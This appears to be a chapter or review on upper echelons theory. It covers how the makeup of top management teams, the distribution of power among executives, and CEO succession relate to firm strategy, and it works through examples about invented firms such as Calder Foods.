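An average correlation near zero could mean that heterogeneity in the top team hardly ever matters, or that it helps some firms and harms others. Suppose heterogeneity has a correlation of 0.2 with strategic change in fast-moving industries and −0.2 in stable ones. If there are equal numbers of studies of each, the average is zero, even though heterogeneity explains 4% of the variance in strategic change in both.

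Homberg and Bui's count of significant results gives some support to the second possibility.

| Team members differ in | Estimates | Significantly negative | Significantly positive | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 93 | 20 | 29 | 44 |
| Education | 72 | 8 | 13 | 51 |
| Tenure | 76 | 10 | 20 | 46 |
| Gender | 22 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

Of the 263 estimates, 38 were significantly negative and 64 significantly positive. If heterogeneity never had any effect, about 5% would be significant by chance, or six or seven in each direction. Researchers would have had to run about 2,560 tests to get 64 positive results by chance alone. This isn't impossible, since they can try many versions of a model, and several estimates from one study can repeat the same fluke. But real differences between settings more easily explain at least some of the results, especially those for function.

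Identifying these settings has been harder. Hambrick and Mason expected mixed teams to do better in turbulent conditions, and Homberg and Bui interpret their own results as evidence that uncertainty matters. However, their variable records whether a study controlled for environmental uncertainty, not how much uncertainty its firms faced. The estimated difference was also tiny, about 0.005 on the scale of a correlation.

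Wallrich and colleagues found more positive correlations between diversity and performance when tasks were complex or required creativity, which describes much of an executive's work. Two of the earlier meta-analyses they summarize looked at executive teams separately. One found that this link was more positive in executive and research teams, and the other found that differences in personality, values and culture harmed teamwork more among executives. These findings match the two original predictions, although the meta-analyses studied different kinds of diversity.

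Wallrich and colleagues considered many such conditions and still found few substantial correlations. Anyone who believes that large effects are cancelling out therefore has to name a condition that researchers have not yet measured well. Wallrich and colleagues suggest more research on teams' cultures and on how members regard diversity. How long a team had existed and how much its members depended on one another made no substantial difference in their data, so these conditions are less promising. The relationship might also be curved, with some variety helping and too much doing harm, in which case a straight line fitted to the data could be flat.

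### What kind of experience

Results are more encouraging for the kind of experience executives have. Saeed and colleagues found that entrepreneurial experience and skills predicted entrepreneurship, while diversity predicted it only weakly. Wang and colleagues report links between particular kinds of chief executive experience and matching strategic actions. These findings are closer to the original claim of upper echelons theory, that people choose what their careers have taught them to see and value.

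They also matter more for the question of whose goals a firm serves. Suppose two meter makers have top teams with the same Blau index of 0.61. One team has three accountants, two engineers and a salesman, and the other has three engineers, two salespeople and an accountant. A theory based only on heterogeneity would predict that the two firms change strategy by about the same amount. Upper echelons theory would predict that the second spends more on sensors, at least if the engineers have enough power to get their way. A researcher could test this by recording which functions each team's members came from, as well as how much they differed, and then comparing what the firms spent money on.

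## Inside the top team: who has power and how far members act together

In a 1994 chapter, ten years after he and Mason proposed studying whole top teams, Hambrick questioned whether many of them were really teams. He wrote instead of top management groups, since senior executives may each run a separate part of the firm and rarely work together. This affects what a researcher can infer from a group's makeup, because executives who seldom talk cannot pool their experience, and those with no say in a decision cannot bring their values to it. An average of five executives' backgrounds might therefore not describe anyone who made the decision.

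*The Myth of the Top Management Team* strictly defines a real team as one whose members have complementary skills, share a purpose, performance goals and an approach, and hold one another accountable. Many chief executives who try to build such a team at the top see few gains in performance. One reason may be that much senior work doesn't require a team. For example, a finance director negotiating a loan has little to gain from consulting the head of research.

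### Behavioral integration

Behavioral integration is Hambrick's term for the extent to which a top group acts as a team. He defined it as the degree to which the group "engages in mutual and collective interaction" (quoted in Heavey, Simsek and colleagues, 2024, *Behavioral Integration at 30*). Its three parts are exchanging information, collaborating and making decisions jointly.

Calder Foods, an invented maker of frozen meals, has five top executives and $100 million to invest. Its head of marketing hears that supermarkets want more vegetarian meals and exchanges information by telling her colleagues before they draw up the annual plan. The head of operations collaborates by lending her a production line for trials, though this raises his costs. All five then decide together how much to invest, instead of bargaining privately with the chief executive. A firm can have some of these behaviors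 without the others. For example, Calder's executives might share everything they know and still leave every decision to their chief executive.

Researchers usually measure integration by asking executives how well various statements describe their team. In 2005, Zeki Simsek and colleagues published a widely used scale, developed with survey data from 402 firms. Its statements include whether members help a colleague who has too much work and whether they exchange good ideas. The part on joint decisions includes whether members tell one another when their actions affect someone else's work. A team could do this well even if the chief executive decided everything alone, so a high score is better evidence of coordination than of an equal say.

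Simsek and colleagues looked for the sources of integration in the chief executive, the team and the firm. Each explained some of the differences in integration between teams, and the three together explained the most. This implies that a chief executive can influence how closely a team works together but does not fully control it.

Ling, Simsek and colleagues (2008), in *Transformational Leadership's Role in Promoting Corporate Entrepreneurship*, argue that transformational chief executives influence their team's integration and its willingness to take risks. If so, close teamwork may result from one person's power. A chief executive could build an integrated team by hiring people who already share their aims, and its joint decisions would then match the chief executive's wishes without anyone having to give way.

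### What integrated teams do differently

In a 2006 study, Michael Lubatkin, Simsek and colleagues surveyed chief executives and other top-team members at 139 small and medium-sized firms. Firms with more integrated teams were more ambidextrous, meaning that they developed new business while also improving what they already did. Ambidextrous firms reported better performance relative to others.

The two aims compete for the same people and money. If Calder puts its best engineers to work on vegetarian meals, its lasagne factory loses them. The head of operations is more likely to accept this if he understands the plan and trusts his colleagues to help him later. In a less integrated team, he might hide his spare capacity, and Calder would keep making lasagne regardless of its official strategy.

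Yitzhack Halevi, Carmeli and Brueller, in *Ambidexterity in SBUs*, surveyed 245 top team members and 883 employees in 101 small business units. They found a positive link between behavioral integration and ambidexterity, but stress that it depends on how fast the environment is changing. Carmeli and Schaubroeck, in *Top management team behavioral integration, decision quality, and organizational decline*, surveyed 116 top teams and found that those reporting more integration made better strategic decisions.

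Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own workplace. Executives at a successful firm may conclude from its success that they work well together, and those at a failing firm may blame their colleagues. Questioning several people at each firm reduces the influence of any one person's mood, but it doesn't correct for an impression they all share. Success may also make cooperation easier, because spare resources give executives less to fight over.

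The samples are also mostly small firms and units, where the top executives probably see one another every day. The same effects may not hold at a multinational whose division heads live on different continents.

Adding the three parts into one score can hide differences between them. *Behavioral integration in the boardroom* examined them separately on boards of directors. Joint decision making predicted all the measures of board performance, information exchange predicted only strategic leadership, and collaboration predicted none. Directors meet less often than executives, so we can't assume that the same holds for executive teams. But if it does, a team that collaborates and shares information may gain little unless its members also make decisions together.

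### How much members depend on one another

Some top teams need integration more than others. Barrick, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *The moderating role of top management team interdependence*, studied 94 top teams and found that the link between how members worked together and how well the team performed depended on how interdependent the members were.

Interdependence might also explain some of the mixed results on team heterogeneity. Hambrick, Humphrey and Gupta (2015), in *Structural Interdependence Within Top Management Teams*, reasoned that differences between executives should matter more when their jobs require them to work together. An engineer and a banker who run separate divisions have little to quarrel about and few chances to learn from each other. In a sample of technology firms, Hambrick and colleagues found that interdependence strongly altered how heterogeneity related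 to both executives' departures and firm performance.

They distinguished three kinds of interdependence, which Aktan and Weis (2026) also measured in *Changing From the Top*. Horizontal interdependence is high when executives run functions that depend on one another, such as marketing and production, and low when they run self-contained divisions. Vertical interdependence is high when executives are peers and low when there are many ranks among them. Reward interdependence is high when their pay depends on the whole firm's results.

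Aktan and Weis studied 182 changes of chief executive at large American firms from 2007 to 2018. They conclude that chief executives hired from outside increased horizontal, vertical and reward interdependence in their top teams, and that more powerful outsiders increased the first two more. However, the simple correlations between hiring an outsider and later horizontal or reward interdependence were only 0.02. The conclusion therefore depends on the statistical adjustments, including one to account for firms in need of change being more likely to hire outsiders.

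A top team can become flatter without power becoming more equal. Aktan and Weis count a chief operating officer as an extra rank, so a chief executive who abolishes that post makes the team flatter. The remaining executives are then more equal to one another, but none ranks close enough to the chief executive to be an obvious rival. Researchers who want to know whose goals will prevail therefore have to measure power directly.

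### Finkelstein's four kinds of power

In 1992, Sydney Finkelstein divided executives' power into four kinds and chose indicators for each, most of which researchers could find in public records.

| Kind of power | Source | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Formal position | Rank of title, number of titles, pay relative to colleagues |
| Ownership | Shares and ties to the founder | Own shares, family's shares, being the founder or a relative |
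| Expert | Ability to deal with the firm's critical problems | Relevant expertise, number of functions and posts experienced |
| Prestige | Standing outside the firm | Seats on other boards, the standing of those organizations, an elite education |

Expert power is similar to the power departments have in strategic contingencies theory. Prestige is useful because well-connected executives can bring in information and support, and outsiders may trust a firm more when they respect the people running it.

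Finkelstein tested the indicators in three studies, using data on 1,763 top managers in three industries, and found strong support for the four kinds of power. He also found that the link between executives' traits and strategy is stronger when power is taken into account, as we would expect if powerful executives' preferences count for more.

But an executive who owns a tenth of a firm has both influence over colleagues and a reason to care about the share price. If firms led by large shareholders make different choices, the shareholders may have won more arguments or may have wanted different things. Finding that a measure that includes ownership predicts better is not enough to show which is true.

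### From power scores to a prediction

Two of Calder's five top executives (40%) come from finance, counting the chief executive, who is a former banker. For each kind of power, a researcher divides 100 points among the five executives, then averages the results.

| Executive | Structural | Ownership | Expert | Prestige | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (finance) | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
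| Finance director (finance) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Head of operations | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Head of marketing | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Head of research | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The two finance executives make up 40% of the team but have 65% of the measured power. Each would spend $70 million of Calder's $100 million on buying rivals, while each of the other three would spend $20 million on that and the rest on new meals. If all five count equally, the predicted spending on acquisitions is 0.40 × $70 million plus 0.60 × $20 million, or $40 million. Weighting by power raises it to 0.65 × $70 million plus 0.35 × $20 million, or $52.5 million. The weighting therefore changes the prediction from Calder putting new products first to Calder favouring growth by acquisition.

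The prediction depends on how the researcher combines the four kinds of power. Counting only expertise gives the finance executives 50% of the power and a prediction of $45 million, while counting only ownership gives them 80% and a prediction of $60 million. Averaging all four gives a seat on a charity's board about as much weight as a block of shares, which may be reasonable in an argument about reputation but not in a vote on a takeover.

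Power also affects how diverse a team effectively is. On the Blau index, Calder's team scores 0.72 for functional diversity when members count equally and about 0.54 when they are weighted by power. This might explain some weak findings on heterogeneity, because a team can have diverse members even when only one point of view influences its decisions. *Top Management Team Heterogeneity*, an eight-year field study of the top teams at a global financial services company, supports this explanation. It compared actual differences in executives' thinking with the usual substitutes, such as age and function, and found that power confounded all the measures.

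### The chief executive's share of pay

Collecting data on all four kinds of power is laborious, and some researchers use pay as a measure instead. Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2011), in *The CEO pay slice*, divided the chief executive's pay by the total pay of the firm's top five executives. Because all five work for the same firm, anything that raises everyone's pay, such as the firm's size, has little effect on this ratio.

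Firms whose chief executives received a larger share of the top executives' total pay tended to have lower market value relative to their assets and lower accounting profits. Investors also reacted less favourably to these firms' acquisition announcements. These results fit the idea that a chief executive whom colleagues can't restrain will buy other companies to run a bigger one.

These results also fit other explanations, as Bebchuk and colleagues recognize. A large pay slice could mean that the chief executive is unusually important to the firm, or can extract more pay than the job requires. *CEO Centrality* (2007), an earlier version of the research, used the same measure for the chief executive's relative ability, contribution or power. A troubled firm may also have to pay a great deal to attract a new leader, in which case the trouble would have caused the large slice.

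The measure also doesn't capture how power is divided among the other executives. Two firms' chief executives might both receive 40% of the top five's pay. In the first firm, the other four executives get 15% each, while in the second, a co-founder gets 36% and the remaining three get 8% each. The chief executive's slice is the same in both firms, but the second chief executive has a rival who may be able to block almost anything.

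### Concentrated power and strategic change

A chief executive who doesn't need colleagues' consent should find it easier to change a firm's direction. Greve and Mitsuhashi (2007) tested this in *Power and Glory* by tracking how Japanese shipbuilding and robotics firms changed their diversification. Firms with larger power differences within the top team changed strategy more. This held for the overall size of changes, for changes that broke with the firm's previous direction and for changes after performance had fallen. Firms in which the power of particular departments had become institutionalized changed less.

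Like other studies of strategic change, this one does not show what the leaders wanted. A leader who holds most of the power and likes the firm's current course can also keep it there for decades, as Henry Ford did. The distribution of power within the team may therefore predict how closely a firm follows its leader better than it predicts whether the firm will change.

Autocrats may be rare among chief executives. For *Power Relationships Among Top Managers* (2006), researchers asked top managers at 51 hospitals about power among their colleagues. The chief executive was almost always the most powerful, but no hospital had a dominant chief executive surrounded by powerless colleagues. One-person rule might be more common in other industries, because hospitals cannot easily do without the skills of their senior doctors and nurses.

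### Do the measures agree?

Peers' judgments and job titles mostly agree about who is at the top. They are less likely to agree about the rest of the team, where titles are similar and personal influence varies. In *Top Management Team Power in China*, Ke, Mao and colleagues developed a separate measure for Chinese listed firms. It was positively related to all four of Finkelstein's kinds of power, and also related to three others that matter in Asia, including political connections. This is encouraging, though measures agree to some extent because they share indicators. For example, pay is one of Finkelstein's indicators and the only indicator used in the pay slice.

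Two kinds of power may have different effects even when they tend to go together. Parola, Ellis and Golden (2024), in *Top management team gender diversity and power dynamics in times of change*, studied firms that had acquired others. Performance after the deal was worse where female executives had more structural or ownership power, but better where they had more power from an elite education. A researcher who combined these kinds of power into one measure might have found no effect.

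Formal measures can badly overstate a newcomer's power. Aktan and Weis measured a chief executive's power by the pay slice and by whether the chief executive also chaired the board. On this measure, outsiders had more power than insiders (a correlation of 0.23). Yet scholars have long thought that new outsiders have little power, because they have few allies and don't yet know how the firm works. Both can be true, because a board may have to offer high pay and both titles to attract an outsider, who may still have little influence on arrival.

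### Informal influence

Some researchers have tried to include influence that does not come from a formal position. *Top Management Pay* infers chief executives' power from their social capital (their useful relationships) as well as their shareholdings. This measure is broader, but knowing powerful people only gives an executive the opportunity to influence a decision.

For *Top Management Team Constellations and Their Implications for Strategic Decision Making*, researchers filmed meetings of two eight-member top teams and analysed 20 discussions of strategic issues. They later showed executives clips of tense moments and asked what had been going on. The chief executives relied on their formal authority, while their colleagues formed temporary coalitions that could counterbalance it, or at least force the chief executive to justify their position.

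One of the teams ran a Canadian computer game company with about 400 employees. The company's founder was still chief executive, but he had hired an executive producer who did much of the chief executive's job, which a researcher relying on titles would have missed.

Eisenhardt's earlier study of eight microcomputer firms found stable coalitions among executives who were close in age or had nearby offices. If alliances last, a researcher can identify the powerful group once and use its preferences to predict many decisions. But if they change with each issue, as in the filmed meetings, the researcher needs to know who cares about that issue. The two studies used different methods and covered only ten firms between them, too few to tell which pattern is more common.

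The powerful group may also include people outside the official team. The filmed study cites Ma and Seidl, who found that new chief executives form a circle of close collaborators that can differ from the top team at first and only gradually merges with it. This circle resembles Thompson's inner circle. Filming the official team's meetings would not show what such a group had already decided.

### One person, a few or the whole team

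The chief executive's preferences alone should best predict what a firm does when the chief executive can carry out the decision without colleagues' help. A founder who owns most of the shares can sell the firm over everyone's objections, but may be unable to make it a leader in vegetarian cooking if the head of research has the expertise and doesn't want to use it. The best predictor can therefore differ between decisions within the same firm.

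In most large firms, a few powerful people are probably the best guide to the firm's choices, because the chief executive leads but needs some colleagues more than others. The hospital study suggests this, as does Finkelstein's finding that weighting executives by power improves prediction. The whole team becomes a better guide as power becomes more equal, roles become more interdependent and members decide together. High behavioral integration is not enough, since a close team may just agree with its leader. If executives run separate divisions with little contact, it may be best to predict each division's choices from its head, and the split of money between divisions from the chief executive.

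Calder's five executives would spend $20 million on buying rivals if they took a majority vote, $40 million if they compromised with equal weight for each member, $52.5 million if they weighted the compromise by power, and $70 million if the chief executive decided alone. If the firm spends $70 million, we can't say that the chief executive decided, because the finance director wanted to spend that amount too. We would learn more from a decision on which the two disagreed.

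## Whether control moves when the firm's problems change

The scores that gave Calder's two finance executives 65% of the power cover a single year. Suppose supermarkets then begin to drop frozen meals, and only the head of research knows how to make chilled ones. Thompson's theory and strategic contingencies theory both imply that power will move to whoever can handle the new problem, so the head of research should gain power and the finance executives should lose it. But the finance executives still draw up the budget and brief the board, and they can use both roles to stay in charge.

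Power has circulated if rivals replace those in control as conditions change or a coalition breaks up. Those in control have become entrenched if they keep power even though Calder now needs other skills more than theirs.

A firm can replace its chief executive without changing which function is in charge, as when one finance director succeeds another in the job. When an engineer succeeds a banker, the function changes too. The firm's operative goals change only if it starts spending its money on different ends. This can happen without a succession, as when a banker who has run Calder for ten years decides to put new meals first. Researchers know most about changes of person, because firms announce a new chief executive, and least about changes of goal.

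### The iron law of oligarchy

Robert Michels argued that leaders become entrenched: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He based this "iron law" on his account of how members lose control of the people to whom they delegate decisions. Members could try to keep control by insisting on approving everything. But Tolbert and Hiatt quote the sociologist James Coleman, who points out that if every member has a veto, the organization can do nothing without unanimous consent. Members therefore usually give their leaders more discretion.

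Leaders gain knowledge that ordinary members lack, and they come to depend on their posts for a living. According to Michels, they protect one another against challenges from below. When they can't suppress a challenger, he argued, they bring the challenger into the leadership, which leaves the ordinary members without a leader of their own.

This last step, called co-optation, could mislead a researcher who measures power by counting committee seats. Calder's finance executives might give the head of research a place on the acquisitions committee and a larger bonus, then go on buying rivals. Power would seem to have moved, but the spending would be the same. Thompson would expect a newcomer with scarce skills to bargain for more than a seat and a bonus, so the budget is a better guide to who has power than the list of committee members.

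For companies, Tolbert and Hiatt find a close parallel in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), in which Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described what happened once a company's shares were spread among thousands of small shareholders. Top managers picked the directors, the directors proposed candidates for the next board, and the scattered shareholders had little choice but to approve them. Berle and Means offered little evidence that managers used this freedom against the owners, though they listed railroads that had failed through financial mismanagement. Later comparisons of owner-run and manager-run firms gave mixed results.

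Managers have since gained other defences. By the 1990s, most large American companies had adopted poison pills, which are arrangements to issue stock that make a takeover much more expensive. Many had also promised their executives golden parachutes, which are large payments if they lose their jobs. But these defences do not always keep an executive in office. Robert Nardelli's power as chief executive of Home Depot made him more expensive to replace, but the company still fired him, with a severance package of $210 million.

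Boards seem to exert less control over a chief executive the longer that person stays. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, used data from 1920 to 2011 and found that boards become more independent when the chief executive changes and less independent over the new executive's tenure. Longer-serving chief executives are also more likely to become chair of the board. Both entrenchment and bargaining would produce this pattern. The decline in independence was steeper after good performance, which suggests that successful executives can ask for more and that their boards see less need to watch them.

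A powerful executive who survives a crisis may likewise be useful. In *Powerful CEOs in uncertain times*, Zheng found that boards were less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives when conditions were uncertain. These executives performed better without receiving more pay, and Zheng concludes that boards kept them because they were effective. Perhaps they could act quickly and were more willing to share information. Long service is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment unless a researcher can also show that the executive no longer suits the firm's problems.

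### How the risk of replacement changes with tenure

The two views differ on whether a chief executive's risk of losing the job falls or rises with each year in office. It should fall if people come to take the leader's position for granted, and rise if opposition builds up. If the risk does rise, it is probably because ambitious colleagues tire of waiting and the firm's problems increasingly differ from those the executive was hired to solve.

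In *Political Dynamics and the Circulation of Power*, Ocasio (1994) tested these models on American industrial corporations from 1960 to 1990. He used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a sitting chief executive will leave in a given year and how that chance varies with conditions such as the firm's results. The rate of succession rose during the first decade of tenure and then slowly declined. Ocasio took the rise as evidence of circulation and the decline as evidence that the survivors' power had become institutionalized.

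The decline is the weaker of these results, because it could appear even if nobody's power ever grew. In a group of 100 new chief executives, half might have secure positions and a 5% chance of leaving each year, while the other half have a 20% chance. In the first year, 12.5% of the group should leave. After ten years, about 30 of the secure executives would remain but only 5 of the others, so the group's rate would have fallen to about 7% even though each executive's chance of leaving had stayed the same.

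This sorting lowers the rate throughout, so the rate rose in the first decade despite it. But ordinary retirement raises the rate, since someone who takes the job at 55 turns 65 after ten years and may leave without any contest for control. The rise therefore supports circulation only to the extent that it is steeper than retirement alone would make it.

Economic adversity led to the chief executive's replacement in some firms but not others. In Ocasio's data, it did so when prior board tenure was long and the board was large. In hard times, firms with more insiders on the board also replaced their chief executives more often. Inside directors report to the chief executive and owe their careers to that person, but they also know how badly things are going, and one of them may hope to get the job.

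Other studies have also found that performance matters. In *The Changing of the Guard*, Harrison, Torres and Kukalis (1988) studied 671 large American manufacturers from 1978 to 1980 and found that turnover among chief executives and board chairs depended on the firm's performance and the structure of its industry. Jenter and Lewellen (2021) estimated that 38% to 55% of chief executive changes would not have happened if performance had been good. This is far more than the share that researchers can identify as dismissals from announcements, because many executives who leave under pressure say they are retiring.

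These findings count against the iron law as a claim about individuals, because chief executives who fail often lose their jobs. They support contingency theory less than they may seem to, because a firm can replace its chief executive without any change in the skills it needs or the skills its leader has. Profits can collapse in a recession while the firm still needs the same skills, and a board can replace one accountant with another after a bad year.

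### Rivals inside top management

Boards formally dismiss chief executives, but colleagues may start the process. Shen and Cannella (2002), in *Power dynamics within top management and their impacts on CEO dismissal*, studied 387 large American corporations, focusing on dismissals in which an insider took over. They reasoned that senior executives compete with the chief executive, and proposed that the outcome depends on where the chief executive came from, how long they have served, how many of their colleagues are directors, and how many shares those colleagues own. They concluded that senior executives often play an important part in a chief executive's dismissal.

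A seat on the board gives a rival a vote and a chance to speak to the outside directors without going through the chief executive. Shares add votes, though they also give the rival more to lose from poor leadership. Tolbert and Hiatt cite the same study as evidence that chief executives who rose through the firm, and so have allies among their colleagues and directors, are less likely to lose their jobs. The other senior executives can therefore protect a leader or remove one.

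Shen and Cannella inferred this from board membership and shareholdings, and did not observe anyone organizing against a chief executive. Their evidence also concerns changes in who holds power, which can happen without a change in the firm's goals. At Calder, the finance director might persuade the board to dismiss the chief executive, take over, and buy the same rivals the chief executive had planned to buy. Power would then have changed hands only within the finance function.

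Custom can limit who is considered for chief executive. Ocasio (1999), in *Institutionalized action and corporate governance*, found that boards rely on precedent and formal internal career ladders when they choose between insiders and outsiders. A firm that has always promoted from within will tend to do so again. This could keep a narrow group in control for decades, even if no individual leader is hard to remove.

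### What changes after a succession

Margarethe Wiersema reported in 1992 that diversified firms changed their strategy more after appointing an outsider than after promoting an insider. This agrees with the later meta-analysis by Schepker and colleagues. Outsiders have made no promises to people at the firm and have no past decisions there to defend, but the board may have wanted a new direction anyway.

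However, "insider" covers both a retiring chief executive's chosen heir and a rival who took over after a dismissal. The heir has reasons to continue the old strategy, while the rival may have won support by attacking it. If rivals change strategy as much as outsiders do, an average across all insiders won't show this.

It can be hard to tell when a firm's change of direction began, as at General Electric. PwC's *Succeeding the long-serving legend in the corner office* describes how John Flannery, a longtime GE executive, took over from Jeffrey Immelt in 2017 and began a major transformation. The board dismissed him after 14 months and appointed Larry Culp, the first outsider to become chief executive in the company's 126 years. GE split into three companies under Culp, but Flannery had already announced in 2018 that it would separate its health care business. A researcher who compared GE's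 strategy before and after the outsider arrived would credit Culp with a change that an insider had started.

Change also depends on how long the chief executive has been in office. In 1991, Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi described a tenure as a series of seasons. Chief executives first carry out the mandate they were given, then experiment, settle on a theme, make smaller changes to support it, and eventually lose interest. This fits Finkelstein and Hambrick's finding that firms with longer-serving top teams have more persistent strategies.

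In 2015, François Brochet and co-authors compared chief executives' tenure with the market value of listed American firms. Value rose for roughly the first ten years of tenure, flattened, and began to dip after about fifteen. In Ocasio's data, chief executives' risk of replacement was already falling by then, so boards may become less likely to replace them just as the reasons for doing so accumulate. The two studies cover different firms and periods, but together they support the idea of entrenchment more strongly than either does alone.

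### From manufacturing to sales to finance

Over longer periods, functions have gained and lost control of large firms. In a 1987 article, the sociologist Neil Fligstein traced the careers of the presidents of the 100 largest American firms from 1919 to 1979. The table lists the presidents' most common backgrounds in each period and the strategies he associated with them.

| Period | Leading backgrounds | Typical strategy |
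|---|---|---|
| 1919–1939 | Founders and manufacturing | Produce cheaply, and bring supplies and production under one firm |
| 1939–1959 | Sales and marketing | Advertise, and add related products for new markets |
| 1959–1979 | Finance | Buy businesses in unrelated industries and judge each by its return |

Fligstein (1993), in *The Transformation of Corporate Control*, starts earlier, with firms that tried to control their competitors directly. He gives government a larger role than markets. In his account, laws and policies made some ways of running a firm risky or illegal, and executives who had a workable alternative then rose to power.

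Ten years is a long tenure for a president, so a firm that lasted from 1919 to 1979 probably had at least six presidents. The leading background among presidents changed only twice in that time, so most successions must have left the same function in charge.

Contingency theory would predict this sequence if the hardest problem was first making goods, then selling them, and then choosing among many businesses. Fligstein gave a more complicated explanation, arguing that finance executives rose because of firms' strategies, their divisional structure, antitrust law and imitation.

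Diversification and the multidivisional form both gave finance executives an advantage. The president of a firm that makes only tractors can use his or her knowledge of tractors to judge a proposal. If the firm also makes paint and owns hotels, nobody at headquarters knows all three businesses well, but a finance executive can compare their returns on capital. Many such firms adopted the multidivisional form, in which each division runs its own production and sales. Headquarters mainly divides the money among the divisions, which is work that finance executives are trained to do.

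But executives had helped to create this structure. Fligstein (2000, first published in 1985) found in *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* that firms were more likely to adopt it when they had diversified, when their president came from sales or finance, and when other firms in the industry had adopted it. So a finance president could introduce a structure that made a finance successor more useful, much as critics of strategic contingencies theory would have expected.

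Antitrust law is easier to treat as a cause because it came from outside the firm. The Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950 made it harder for a company to buy a competitor or a supplier, so a company that wanted to grow by acquisition had to look in other industries. Financial History (2026) suggests that the law may have been partly responsible for the wave of conglomerates, firms that own many unrelated businesses. The law cannot be the whole explanation, because American Home Products was already selling drugs, floor wax, coffee and insecticides in 1948, when the Federal Trade Commission labelled it a conglomerate.

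Neither circulation nor entrenchment explains imitation well. Fligstein found that firms were more likely to have presidents from finance when others in their industry did. If a board chooses a finance executive because its competitors did, the choice is weak evidence of who had power inside the firm or what its problems were. But firms in the same industry tend to face the same problems, so they could make similar choices without copying each other.

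Zorn and Dobbin (2015) explain that Fligstein's account was provocative because it challenged the business historian Alfred Chandler, who had treated the conglomerate as a functional step in the evolution of American business. Fligstein argued that it resulted from a power struggle, in which managers with finance backgrounds promoted diversification to replace the strategy of their colleagues in sales and marketing. Later events give Fligstein some support. In the 1980s, buyers took over many conglomerates and sold the parts, often at a profit, which suggests that combining the parts had added little value by then. Conglomerates may still have made sense in the 1960s, when few investors could easily spread their money across many industries themselves.

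### What finance presidents wanted firms to do

Marlow Tractor, an invented firm, has $60 million to invest. A president who rose through the factory would build a foundry, which would make each tractor cheaper and earn 8% a year. A president from sales would open dealerships, which would also earn 8% and would raise Marlow's market share from 20% to 25%. A president from finance would buy a car rental chain that earned 12%, and would sell the tractor works if someone offered enough for it.

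All three presidents want Marlow to make money and could announce the same official goal. But the presidents from manufacturing and sales use profit to strengthen Marlow's position in tractors, while the finance president treats tractors as one of many ways to earn a return. When a finance president takes over, the operative goal may therefore change from succeeding in a particular industry to earning a high return in any industry.

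Acquisitions alone do not show that this was the goal, since an executive may also buy businesses to make the firm larger. Selling existing businesses is better evidence. A president who sells a profitable division because it earns only 8% gives up size for return, while one who keeps buying and never sells is probably after growth. The conglomerate builders of the 1960s were known mostly for what they bought, so some may have pursued growth while describing it in financial terms.

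### How finance lost its advantage

By 1980, finance executives held many of the top posts and should have been well placed to choose successors like themselves. Ocasio and Kim (1999), in *The circulation of corporate control*, tested whether they did, using data on 275 new chief executives at large American manufacturers from 1981 to 1992. They treated each selection as both a contest for the job and an argument within the political coalition over the firm's strategy.

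Ocasio and Kim found that finance was becoming a less common background for chief executives. An earlier version of their research, *The circulation of managerial elites* (1995), has the phrase "decline of financial CEOs" in its subtitle. The contingencies that had favoured finance had changed, and firms with poor results tended to choose chief executives with a background in operations. Internal politics also mattered, since the circulation of control helped to explain who got the job even after Ocasio and Kim had taken strategic contingencies and imitation into account. They describe financial chief executives as politically and ideologically obsolete, meaning that these executives were losing the contests for the top job and fewer people accepted their view of what a firm should do.

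This is some of the best evidence against entrenchment at the level of functions, because finance had about as much formal power as a function can have and its advantage still weakened within twelve years. It also shows that contingency theory is incomplete, since falling profits may give a rival from operations an argument against the finance executives, but the rival still has to win over the rest of the coalition.

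Ocasio and Kim also disagreed with Fligstein about how firmly established any function's view of the firm had become. They found that these views, which they called styles, varied between industries and that people contested them. If finance had become an institution, executives would have taken its view for granted, and that view would have been much the same everywhere. Their sample covers only manufacturers, where knowledge of operations is especially valuable, so finance may have stayed dominant for longer in other sectors.

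Finance executives' goals seem to have outlasted their hold on the top job. In the same years, American companies increasingly announced that they existed to increase shareholder value, and many sold divisions that earned too little. The usual explanation is that shareholders gained power and forced managers to serve them. Knafo and Dutta (2019) challenge this explanation in *The Myth of the Shareholder Revolution and the Financialization of the Firm*, emphasizing the part that managers played, going back to the conglomerates. If they are right, an engineer who became chief executive in 1990 might have judged every factory by measures that finance executives had introduced two decades earlier, and so kept much of their goal. If the usual explanation is right, the goal came from outside the firm, and the chief executive's background may not have mattered much.

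Tracing functions has become harder since then because executives' careers have become more varied. Frydman, in *Rising Through the Ranks*, followed American executives from 1936 to 2003. They rarely moved between firms before the mid-1970s but moved more often afterwards. Frydman attributes this to the growing importance of general managerial skills, which she measured by executives' education and the variety of jobs they had held. A chief executive may now have trained as an engineer, run a sales region and spent three years as finance director. A researcher who classifies her by her longest job would count her as an engineer, while one who uses her last job would count her as a finance executive, so they could disagree about whether finance still controls the firm.

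## Whether executives cause strategy or are chosen to fit it

Fligstein associated presidents from finance with firms that grew by buying unrelated businesses. If today's companies led by finance-trained executives make more acquisitions than others, a career in finance may not be what makes those executives want to buy companies. The board's reasons for choosing a chief executive may also affect what the firm buys. Researchers call this problem endogeneity, which arises when the outcome, or something else that drives it, influences the supposed cause.

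### Four explanations for one correlation

Calder Foods, the fictional frozen-meal maker, has a former banker as chief executive and is buying its rivals. The table gives four possible explanations, each with a different implication about who set this goal.

| Explanation | Causal path | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The executive causes the acquisitions | A banking career leads to a belief that buying rivals pays, which leads to acquisitions | The chief executive |
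| The board hired for them | A plan to buy rivals leads the board both to appoint a banker and to approve acquisitions | Whoever controlled the appointment |
| Past strategy drew such people | Earlier acquisitions give finance staff important work, which makes them candidates for the top job, and also make further acquisitions easier | Earlier executives |
| A third factor drives both | Falling demand for frozen meals makes the board want a finance expert, and also makes rivals cheap to buy | Perhaps nobody at Calder |

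Researchers call it selection when a board picks a leader to suit its plans, and reverse causality when a firm's strategy influences who leads it. To find out whether the banker's beliefs matter, we would need to know what Calder would have done under someone else, such as an engineer. If the banker's beliefs caused the acquisitions, an engineer would have bought fewer rivals. If the board wanted the acquisitions, it would have pressed the engineer to make them too.

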